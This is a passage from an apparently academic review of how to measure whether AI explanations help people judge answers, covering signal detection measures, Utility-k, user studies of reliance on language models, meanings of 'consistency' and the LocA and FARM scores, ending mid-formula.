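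Discrimination was therefore about 21 points in both groups. If those acceptance rates held for a system that was right 80% of the time, accuracy would be about 70% with traces and 65% with arguments on both sides. For a system that was right 20% of the time, it would be about 51% with traces and 56% with arguments on both sides. On these numbers, neither format is better in general, and the choice depends on how often the system is right and whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

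Studies must report both how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. From these two rates, readers can calculate discrimination, meaning how well people tell the two apart. They can also estimate how accurate people's decisions would be with a system that has a different error rate, provided people would treat it the same way. A single accuracy figure isn't enough for this. Neither is the rate of overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, because people can reduce it to zero by rejecting everything.

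In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with explanations written by a language model. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, meaning that they ended up with the right answer. The AI was right 60% of the time, so these figures match the study's reported accuracy of 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). Participants could also reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accepted, was at most 52.5%.

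### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, also separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI recommendations, counting accepted correct advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. Across their ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, close to the 80% in the illustration. When it contradicted people's first judgement, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers conclude that people don't distinguish correct from wrong advice well enough and rely on the advice too little.

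The usual measure of ability is called sensitivity, or d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A second measure, the criterion c, is the negative of the average of z(H) and z(F). Here, a negative c means that people lean towards accepting answers.

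*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why it helps to measure both sensitivity and criterion. Participants were trained to spot AI-generated images with 50 artificial examples and only 7 real ones, so they might simply have learned to say "AI" more often. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12, so most of the improvement seems to have come from a better ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones.

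In the illustration above, d′ leads to a different conclusion from simple discrimination. It rises from 0.52 for acceptance rates of 70% and 50% to 0.76 for rates of 90% and 70%, so by this measure the explanations improved people's judgement a little. The criterion also shifts substantially towards accepting answers, from −0.26 to −0.90.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people decide. Suppose someone knows whether one answer in five is correct and guesses on the rest. If they accept 62.5% of the answers they guess on, they accept 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones overall. If they accept 87.5%, those rates rise to 90% and 70%, although their ability hasn't changed. In signal detection theory, answers instead vary in how convincing they feel, and people accept those above some threshold. If people only lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of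 correct answers, they should accept about 78% of wrong ones. They accepted 70%, so under this theory they must have become slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which studies recommender systems that explain their suggestions, uses a sensitivity measure called A′ that does not assume bell-shaped distributions. By its usual formula, A′ also rises in the illustration, from 0.67 to 0.72. Two pairs of percentages are not enough to show which account of how people decide is right. Simple discrimination is easy to calculate and interpret, and readers can calculate the other measures if a study reports both acceptance rates.

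Calculating d′ from only a few answers causes a further problem. Each of Palod and colleagues' participants saw only four correct answers, and z(100%) would be infinite for anyone who accepted all four. The standard correction, which the study of AI teammates used, adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of correct answers, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction can affect a person's score as much as their judgement does.

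### Utility-k

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, use "utility" for something else. Their score, Utility-k, measures how much explanations help people predict what a model will output. Participants first study k images with the model's classification of each. One group also sees explanations, in the form of heat maps that mark the parts of the image that mattered to the model. Everyone then predicts the model's output for new images, without explanations. The score is a ratio:

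Utility-k = prediction accuracy after training with explanations / prediction accuracy after training without them.

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. In one experiment, a model meant to tell huskies from wolves had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. After five training images, people who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, while people who had seen no explanations correctly predicted 55.7%. Utility-5 was therefore 77.6 / 55.7, or about 1.39.

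This score does not depend on the correct label. If the model calls a husky in the snow a wolf, a participant who predicts "wolf" gets the point. Colin and colleagues made sure the model was wrong on half of the images, so people who only named the animal would do badly. Hiding the explanations during the test also matters, because an explanation that revealed the model's output would otherwise earn a perfect score.

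Utility-k also depends on the starting point because it is a ratio. An improvement from 50% to 60% gives 1.2, while one from 80% to 90% gives about 1.13. Utility-k measures something closer to consistency, since predicting a model is one way to test whether someone understands it. A person who has learned that the classifier goes by snow can predict its answers, including the wrong ones, but if they can't tell a husky from a wolf, they won't know which answers are wrong. The two sentences about Ghanzi and the Kalahari are enough to decide whether 900,000 km² is correct, but they wouldn't help anyone predict what the system will say about a different desert.

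## Whether explanations rated as helpful improve judgement

People can find an explanation helpful and still judge a system's answers no better than they would without it. To test for this, researchers need the same people to rate the explanations and judge answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. It also matters whether participants can check an answer themselves.

### Two early results

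*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020), whose experiment supplied the wording of the utility statement, also measured how well people judged answers. Its 40 participants each judged 25 answers to HotpotQA questions. Each person saw answers from an existing model, from the human annotators, or from one of two new models that tied the explanation more closely to the answer. The "select and forget" model picks the sentences it considers relevant and ignores the rest, so its answer can come only from sentences that the reader also sees. The "regularised" model keeps the usual design but is trained with an added penalty meant to keep answers and explanations linked.

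The share of correct judgements was 10.8% higher with the regularised model than with the existing model, and 9.2% higher with select and forget. False positives, wrong answers that participants accepted, fell by 6.4% and 9.3% respectively. Overestimation, the share of answers that participants accepted minus the share that were correct, was 2.9% for the existing model, 0.9% for the regularised one and −6.4% for select and forget, whose users underestimated its accuracy.

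The models gave different answers as well as different explanations, and some wrong answers are easier to spot than others, so better explanations may not account for the whole improvement. Participants mostly had to judge from the sentences on the screen, because the researchers excluded responses from anyone who already knew the answer. The researchers measured utility through both ratings and observation, but the paper presents the ratings only as a chart and doesn't compare them with accuracy. It does compare accuracy with the leaderboard's F1 score, and the three models' order by F1 was the reverse of their order by accuracy. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six.

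*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with performance. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the 65 people who received explanations saw a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and for the other half they saw photographs of four meals that it had identified as similar.

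Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. When the AI was right, they answered 81% of questions correctly with ingredient lists and 78% with photographs, a difference that was not significant. When it was wrong, they answered 48% correctly with the lists and 63% with the photographs. Each question had two possible answers, so participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations with the lists, which most of them preferred, and 37% with the photographs. Discrimination, the gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong recommendations, was 29 percentage points with the lists and 41 with the photographs.

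This difference barely shows in overall accuracy, which works out at about 73% with the lists and 74% with the photographs, because the AI was right three times out of four. People were worse at catching the mistakes of the AI they preferred, even though they did not perform worse overall.

Participants had only a limited ability to check the recommendations, since 18 other people working without AI were right just 46% of the time. But they could sometimes spot a mistake by comparing the photographs, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

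The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. They predicted equally well with both explanations, but 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can largely ignore it when they make their own decision.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

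Language models usually explain their answers, even when not asked to, and many products add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately and together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

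The study measured utility through both observation and ratings. Participants gave their own final answer, then rated on a seven-point scale whether the response "includes information that helps me determine what my final answer should be". This item is close to the utility statement from the 2022 study, but it covers the whole response, not just the explanation. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet.

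| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Rated help, correct answers | Rated help, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

Discrimination was negative without sources because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On these questions, the wrong answer tended to sound more likely than the right one.

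Explanations roughly doubled the helpfulness rating and made people accept more answers, both correct (up 11.0 points) and wrong (up 4.6 points). This gives the explanations an actual utility of 6.4 points, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant, and they conclude that explanations increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Sources had a clearer effect, raising acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, for an actual utility of 16.2 points.

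Participants rated explanations as slightly more helpful than sources, although sources improved their judgement more. Adding an explanation to sources raised the helpfulness rating by about another point, but discrimination fell slightly.

Sources probably helped mostly the people who opened them. When participants clicked on at least one link, they accepted 81.7% of correct answers and 63.0% of wrong ones. When they had links but didn't click any, they accepted correct and wrong answers at about the same rate (74.8% and 75.8%). Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led mostly to accurate pages, which users of a real product can't count on.

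Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. They also rated the quality of the justification lower when there was a contradiction, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

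The researchers found these contradictions in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers rather than planting them, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected correct answers because of one. Even when the explanation contained a contradiction, people accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers and rated the justification well above the midpoint.

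### Problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult entrance exam, which left them almost no way to check the AI's answers. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, and that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. The paper gives two slightly different sets of acceptance rates, and the table below uses the one that lists wrong answers directly. The last column shows the share of responses in which participants said the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

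| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | "Helped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | not asked |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

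People discriminated between correct and wrong answers better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and traces helped as much as arguments for and against. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, and only the one-sided argument made them accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

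Palod and colleagues emphasise a different measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% for the answer alone, 43.9% for the one-sided argument, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for arguments for and against. On this measure too, every type of explanation did better than none, though the best two differ by only one percentage point.

None of these differences is very reliable. Each condition had 25 people and about 100 wrong answers. Even if all the judgements were independent, the gain of about 15 points for traces would have a standard error of about 10, so chance could account for it.

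The study measured utility by observation and did not ask people to rate it. Its question about whether the reasoning had helped is closer to a measure of consistency, and the answers did not track discrimination. The one-sided argument got favourable responses most often and traces least often, although another model had written the argument without access to how the answer was produced.

Within the group that read traces, participants judged answers less accurately when they said that the trace had helped. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly in those cases, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said that it had not helped. These figures imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones, while people who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% and 22%. Discrimination, the difference between the two acceptance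 rates, was about 5 points when people found the trace helpful and about 30 when they did not.

The higher accuracy with traces rated unhelpful does not show that those traces improved judgement, because participants rated them after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. Some traces may also have helped participants spot wrong answers because the reasoning was unconvincing. With arguments for and against, accuracy was instead higher when participants said the explanation had helped (64.0%) than when they said it had not (50.9%).

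Accuracy was higher with explanations only on problems participants did not already know how to solve. The largest gain was on problems they thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against. On problems they said they could not solve, the best result was 58.9%, with a trace, compared with 46.7% for the answer alone. On problems they said they could solve at once, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation, down to 61.5% with arguments for and against. These last figures probably rest on few responses, since few participants were likely to know the solutions. Still, reasons for doubt could plausibly unsettle someone who was already right.

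### Reasoning that participants could check

With easier problems, a reader can go through the steps and find the mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and used school-level arithmetic, HotpotQA questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning in all six formats, and the researchers kept only problems it answered correctly in every format.

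The study tested whether people could find errors by putting a single mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, into 42 of the traces. Participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to pick the faulty step or say there was none. On another problem they rated how easy each format was to understand, and at the end chose their favourite.

| Format | What the reader sees | Favourite of | False alarms on sound reasoning | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
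|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, with little or no reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | Plain successive steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | Reasoning behind the most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan first | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Subproblems | Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
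| Template | A general method, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that are not the best for checking. The plan-first format was the most popular, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain steps. However, only 13 people preferred the plan-first format, against 11 for plain steps, so one changed vote would have made it a tie. Participants also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on the reasoning.

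Participants' answers to more specific questions were often accurate. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 chose plain steps, more than chose any other format. When asked which made errors easiest to locate, 13 chose subproblems and 10 chose plain steps, the two formats in which people located the most errors. They did less well on broader questions. Sixteen said the plan-first format made them most confident in a decision, and 16 chose subproblems as the best for critical evaluation, although that format led to the most false alarms. Asking about a particular task may therefore produce better ratings than asking for a favourite.

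The false-alarm rates are harder to compare because they come from few judgements (7.7% and 19.2% match 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26). The error-finding scores are also harder to compare because they do not all come from the same mix of problems, as the researchers inserted errors into HotpotQA reasoning in only two formats, subproblems and templates. The study measured error-finding, which is only part of utility, because a reader can find a faulty step without knowing whether the final answer is wrong.

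Schröppel tested the labelled and linked reasoning steps described earlier, which he designed to make a model's work easier to check. Eighty people judged two right and two wrong solutions to arithmetic word problems. When they thought a solution was wrong, they wrote a correction, and the model tried again from that point. Of the 80 people, 37 saw the labelled steps and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

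Participants who saw labelled steps rated the system as significantly more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and significantly easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). Trust was about the same in both groups. But participants with labelled steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. Since half of the solutions were wrong, this corresponds to discrimination of 24 and 36 points. Their corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% in the other group. Neither difference in performance was significant, so the labelled steps may not have harmed performance, but there is no sign that they improved it.

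Participants who saw labelled steps were also less likely to recognise at least one wrong solution (13 of 37, compared with 24 of 43 who saw ordinary reasoning). The success rate for corrections covers only the participants who did. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because the labelled version was about three times as long. A neat layout may also make readers think someone has already checked the work. Participants rated the usefulness of the whole system at the end, so those who had missed both errors had no reason to give it a lower rating.

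### High quality scores without better decisions

Many developers never ask users and rely on scores for the quality of the text. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such scores predict usefulness, using a method whose explanations of electricity forecasts had already scored well. They observed utility instead of collecting ratings of it, and used two language models in place of readers. The models made 2,730 judgements and could check the explanations to some extent, because they also received the data behind each forecast.

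In one task, the language models estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time without the written explanation and 39.2% with it. Another task included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Reported confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation to 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Confidence did not differ significantly between the real explanation and the placebo, so the presence of any text may have been enough to raise it.

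The clearest result came from forecasts based on corrupted data, such as very low past consumption in winter. The language models judged whether each forecast was reliable. Without explanations, they correctly accepted 95.0% of the reliable forecasts and wrongly accepted 70.0% of the unreliable ones. With explanations, these rates rose to 98.3% and 85.0%. The gap between them fell from 25 points to about 13, so the models became worse at telling the two kinds of forecast apart, because the explanations described the corrupted figures as though they made sense.

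People might be more easily swayed by fluent prose, or they might notice at once that a family can't heat its home in January on almost no electricity. Still, the experiment shows that an average over ordinary cases can hide harm in unusual ones.

### When ratings and behaviour agree

Ratings often agree with whether people accept an answer, but this is a weaker kind of agreement than it may seem. For example, in *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions along with the model's reasoning, which was either sound or contained a deliberate flaw. Flawed reasoning lowered trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5 and acceptance of the answer from 94% to 86%.

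Participants noticed the flaws and acted on them, but this did not necessarily improve their decisions. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning starts with the claim that Miami is in California. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that claim made a mistake, though an understandable one if they didn't know where Miami is. The study varied the reasoning but not the answer, and participants did not rate utility, so it measured how reasoning affects trust and acceptance rather than actual utility.

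Sun and colleagues also added a sentence expressing the model's confidence or doubt to some of the reasoning. Acceptance was 96% with a confident sentence, 91% with none and 84% with a doubtful one, and trust followed the same order. The sentence changed both trust and behaviour without giving any evidence about the question, so the two can agree because of persuasion alone.

Ratings are a better guide to actual utility when the flaws that make explanations unconvincing are more common for wrong answers. Theta's contradictions, for example, occurred only with wrong answers and lowered both ratings and acceptance. Access to evidence has a similar effect. With an explanation alone, Kim and colleagues' participants rated the help they got slightly higher when the answer was wrong, but with sources they rated it higher when the answer was right. Comparing the average ratings for right and wrong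 answers is a simple first test for any study that collects a rating for each answer. If the averages are the same, the ratings probably reflect something other than help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

People can rate an explanation as helpful without judging the answer any better when the explanation sounds equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. This is likely when a model defends whatever answer it gave and readers don't know enough to find the flaw. It can also happen when readers could find the flaw but don't look, as with the arithmetic problems in Schröppel's study. Checking takes effort, and a clear, well-organised text can make it seem unnecessary. People also seldom learn how well they judged. Kim and colleagues' participants received no feedback after each question, so those who had accepted a wrong answer because its explanation sounded good had no way of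 knowing that it had misled them.

### Why ratings still matter

Buçinca and colleagues warn against relying on ratings, but they give a reason to collect them. Preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI system's explanations in real use. In an experiment, the explanation is usually on the screen and participants are there to do the task. Outside experiments, people can skip an explanation they find tedious or switch to another product.

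Suppose one explanation improves discrimination by 20 points among people who read it, but only a quarter of users do. If it does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 5 points. If a more pleasant explanation improves discrimination by 10 points and four-fifths of users read it, the average gain is 8 points. An experiment in which everyone reads the explanation would favour the first, even though the second helps users more on average. Researchers might have noticed this problem from the ratings.

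People do not always use what they rate highly, so it is uncertain how much warning links to sources give. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links raised helpfulness ratings for correct answers from 2.6 to 4.9. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and participants opened links in only about a quarter of the cases where they had them. Many seem to have taken the presence of sources as a reason to believe the answer, and some wrote that answers with sources felt more credible.

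A satisfying explanation can stop people from checking an answer. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, participants wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. In a real conversation, some of those questions might have exposed the mistake.

The argument that people avoid explanations they dislike is about use over time, but none of these experiments followed people for longer than a short session. To test it, researchers could let people open or ignore explanations over several weeks and record their ratings, use and accuracy. If two explanations lead to equally good judgement, it makes sense to choose the one people prefer. But if the preferred one leads people to accept more wrong answers, its popularity makes the problem worse because more people will read it.

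## Explanation consistency: showing how the model reached its answer

Schuff and colleagues measured consistency with the statement "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer". This measures whether readers feel they understand how the model reached its answer, though the name "consistency" probably suggests a measure of whether the explanation fits the answer. Readers can feel they understand even when the explanation doesn't fit.

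The husky classifier had learned to rely on snow. A heat map that marks the snow is a poor argument for calling the animal a wolf, but it gives a good idea of how the model decided, so a reader should agree with the statement. Conversely, a textbook proof beside a correct answer fully supports it, but a reader who suspects that the model had memorised the answer should disagree.

### What the statement covers

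Like the utility statement, this one is about help, and it concerns one answer, not the system in general.

"How the model came up with its answer" could mean which information the model used or what it did with that information. The explanations in the 2022 study were copied sentences, which could show only which information the model used. Participants could not see inside the model, and presumably worked out the answer from the sentences and assumed that the model had done the same. One participant complained, "It doesn't really state how it came up with this answer", because the explanation was about other fights. This participant judged the model's process by whether the sentences related to the answer.

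Schuff and colleagues do not explain why they called this rating consistency. However, they describe LocA, the score for whether the answer appears inside the explanation, as an "answer-explanation consistency measure", and they mention consistency and understandability side by side as different aspects of quality. So the word probably referred to the fit between answer and explanation before it became the name of a rating.

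The link between fit and understanding goes back to *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, which argues that an explanation should contain everything the model used, so that users can reconstruct its reasoning, and nothing it did not use, because extra material is confusing. The paper describes two failures in existing models. "Silent facts" are sentences a model uses but leaves out of the explanation, and "unused facts" are sentences it includes although they are unrelated to the answer. On this view, a close fit produces understanding, so the 2022 rating is named after the fit but worded in terms of the understanding that should result.

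That does little harm if explanations are faithful, which the 2022 paper explicitly assumes. If they are not, an explanation can fit the answer and still give the reader a clear picture of a process that never took place. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether the reader's feeling of understanding is accurate.

### Other things called consistency

Researchers use the same word, or its opposite, for at least four other properties.

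| Meaning | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (the 2022 rating) | A person reports that the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer | The answer is "northern coast", the explanation gives the size of the Kalahari, and the reader can't see where the answer came from |
| Support | The explanation gives grounds for the answer shown | The answer is 900,000 km², but the explanation is about a different subject |
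| Freedom from contradiction | The claims in an explanation, or in several explanations of the same material, can all be true together | A model explains one answer by saying that a picture contains a dog and another by saying that it doesn't |
| Stability | Repeated runs and similar inputs get similar explanations | The same question brings up different supporting sentences on Monday and Tuesday |
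| Agreement across models | Models that give the same outputs get the same explanations | Two classifiers label every photo alike, but the heat maps mark snow for one and ears for the other |

A person can judge whether an explanation supports an answer by reading just the two of them. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) asked three annotators per explanation whether it justified the answer. They scored the responses "no", "weak no", "weak yes" and "yes" as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and averaged the scores for each explanation. Annotators could answer this question just as well about an explanation written by a human, because it does not mention how the model works.

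Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, used "consistency" to mean something close to support. Twenty-four students compared pairs of language models on ten questions about digital circuits. One criterion was "Whether the models' reasoning and conclusions appeared consistent", and students could choose either model, both or neither. None of the models gave the official answer on the first seven questions. They often used a standard textbook circuit instead of the one in the diagram. If a model reasoned soundly about the wrong circuit and so reached a wrong conclusion, a student would still be right to call its reasoning and conclusion consistent.

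Contradictions can be harder to notice because each explanation may look fine by itself. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched automatically for contradictions in the explanations of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They created contradictory versions of each explanation, trained a second model to work backwards from a contradictory version to an input that might produce it, and gave that input to the original model. In one case, the original model generated "Snowboarding is done outside" for one input and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for an almost identical one. Starting from 9,824 test cases, they found about 443 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations with realistic inputs, a success rate of 4.5%, after finding none by hand.

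Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that processes the same picture twice to answer two different questions. It might detect a dog the first time and miss it the second, in which case both explanations would accurately describe what happened. A reader who saw only one of them could reasonably rate it 7 on the 2022 statement.

How well a model justifies its answers is also a poor guide to how often it contradicts itself. On a set of common-sense questions, Jang and colleagues found that a model called WT5-base justified its answers better than one called CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on their scale from 0 to 1). But their attack found contradictions for 0.95% of the test questions with WT5-base and 0.42% with CAGE. These rates come from very few cases, with only 13 contradictions found in WT5-base. On the sentence task that Camburu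 and colleagues had used, the better-rated of two models had far fewer contradictions (3.1% against 12.9%).

Stability is a property of the method that produces explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "consistency" to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations and "continuity" to mean that similar inputs get similar ones. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same distinction. A language model may word its reasons differently every time, so a researcher testing for stability has to decide whether a paraphrase counts as the same explanation.

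Stability alone does not make an explanation useful. A system that displayed "The model considered all the relevant evidence" beside every answer would be perfectly stable, but nobody would learn how it had reached any of them. For this reason, *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists separability, which means that different cases get different explanations, as its own property. Stability can also be something that users perceive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) began with one term for a method's ability to explain similar cases similarly and another for how users perceive this ability, then merged them because they differ mainly in where researchers measure them.

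Agreement across models is the most disputed of these properties. The 2022 review includes it under consistency as "implementation invariance", meaning that two models that give the same output for every possible input should get the same explanations. This is reasonable for a method that looks only at inputs and outputs, since it cannot distinguish the models. Dembinsky and colleagues object to a looser version, in which models trained on the same data should get similar explanations. Such models can make the same prediction for different reasons (the Rashomon effect). If one classifier relies on snow and another on ears, giving both the same explanation would mislead readers about how at least one of them reached its answer.

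### An item about inconsistencies

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposes the System Causability Scale, a set of ten statements for rating explanations. The seventh is "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations." The paper adapts the scale from a general usability questionnaire that includes the statement "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system."

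The item uses the plural "explanations", so participants must see at least two to compare them, whereas they can rate the 2022 statement after seeing one. The item also leaves "inconsistencies" undefined, so one participant may look for contradictions and another may object that similar cases had different explanations. The fifth statement on the scale, "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", is much closer to the 2022 rating, so Holzinger and colleagues ask about inconsistency and understanding separately.

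Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts which of the ten statements were necessary. Each statement's score was (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of experts and n is the number who called it necessary. A statement scores 1 if all the experts call it necessary and 0 if half do. The statement about inconsistencies scored 0.88. Fewer experts considered the statement about understanding causality necessary, and it scored 0.55, just above the cut-off of 0.49.

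Results from a later experiment give some reason to doubt the inconsistencies item. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Six groups also saw explanations, such as the model's estimate of the player's hand total, and two saw only the suggestions. All participants then filled in the scale, which runs from 1 to 5.

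| Average of the group means | Two groups without explanations | Six groups with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations" | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" | 3.3 | 3.6 |

People who saw no explanations agreed as readily as those who did that they had found no inconsistencies between explanations. Their answer was literally true, since they had none to compare, though some may have been thinking of the suggested moves instead. Each group had only about 13 people, so the gap on the causality item could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) warns that the scale's design prioritizes brevity over validity.

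### LocA and FARM

The 2020 paper introduced two automatic scores that measure how closely a model's answer and explanation are coupled. Neither score requires human annotators to mark sentences, so researchers can also apply both to wrong answers.

LocA, the answer-location score, is the formula already applied to the two explanations of the Ghanzi answer:

LocA = I / (A + O).

I and O are the numbers of answers inside and outside the explanation, and A is the total number of answers. Suppose a system answers ten questions, with seven answers inside the explanation and three outside. LocA is 7 / (10 + 3), or 0.54. This is lower than the share of answers inside the explanation, 0.7, because each outside answer is counted twice in the denominator. Some answers count as neither inside nor outside, for example when the system takes them from an article's title. If two of the three outside answers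 were instead of this kind, LocA would be 7 / (10 + 1), or 0.64.

The existing model in the 2020 study had 67.5% of its answers inside the explanation and 11.6% outside, so its LocA was 0.675 / 1.116, or 0.60. The select-and-forget model, which can use only the sentences it displays, had 71.7% inside and 1.5% outside, for a LocA of 0.71.

A system can get a high LocA by showing more text. In the 2022 study, the artificial system that gave right answers and displayed all ten articles scored 0.998, because the answer was almost certain to be in one of them. The score can also be too low for technical reasons. Schuff and colleagues did not know which passage each leaderboard system had taken its answer from, so they searched the explanation for matching text. S2G-large scored only 0.12, although its F1 was 80% for answers and 88% for supporting sentences. A system that is usually right about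 both should have most of its answers inside its explanations, so the search most likely missed answers that were formatted differently from the articles.

FARM, the fact-removal score, tests whether the answer depends on the explanation. Researchers run the model, delete up to k of the sentences in its explanation, starting with those it considered most relevant, and run it again. They also do this with up to k sentences from outside the explanation. The score is

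FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k)),

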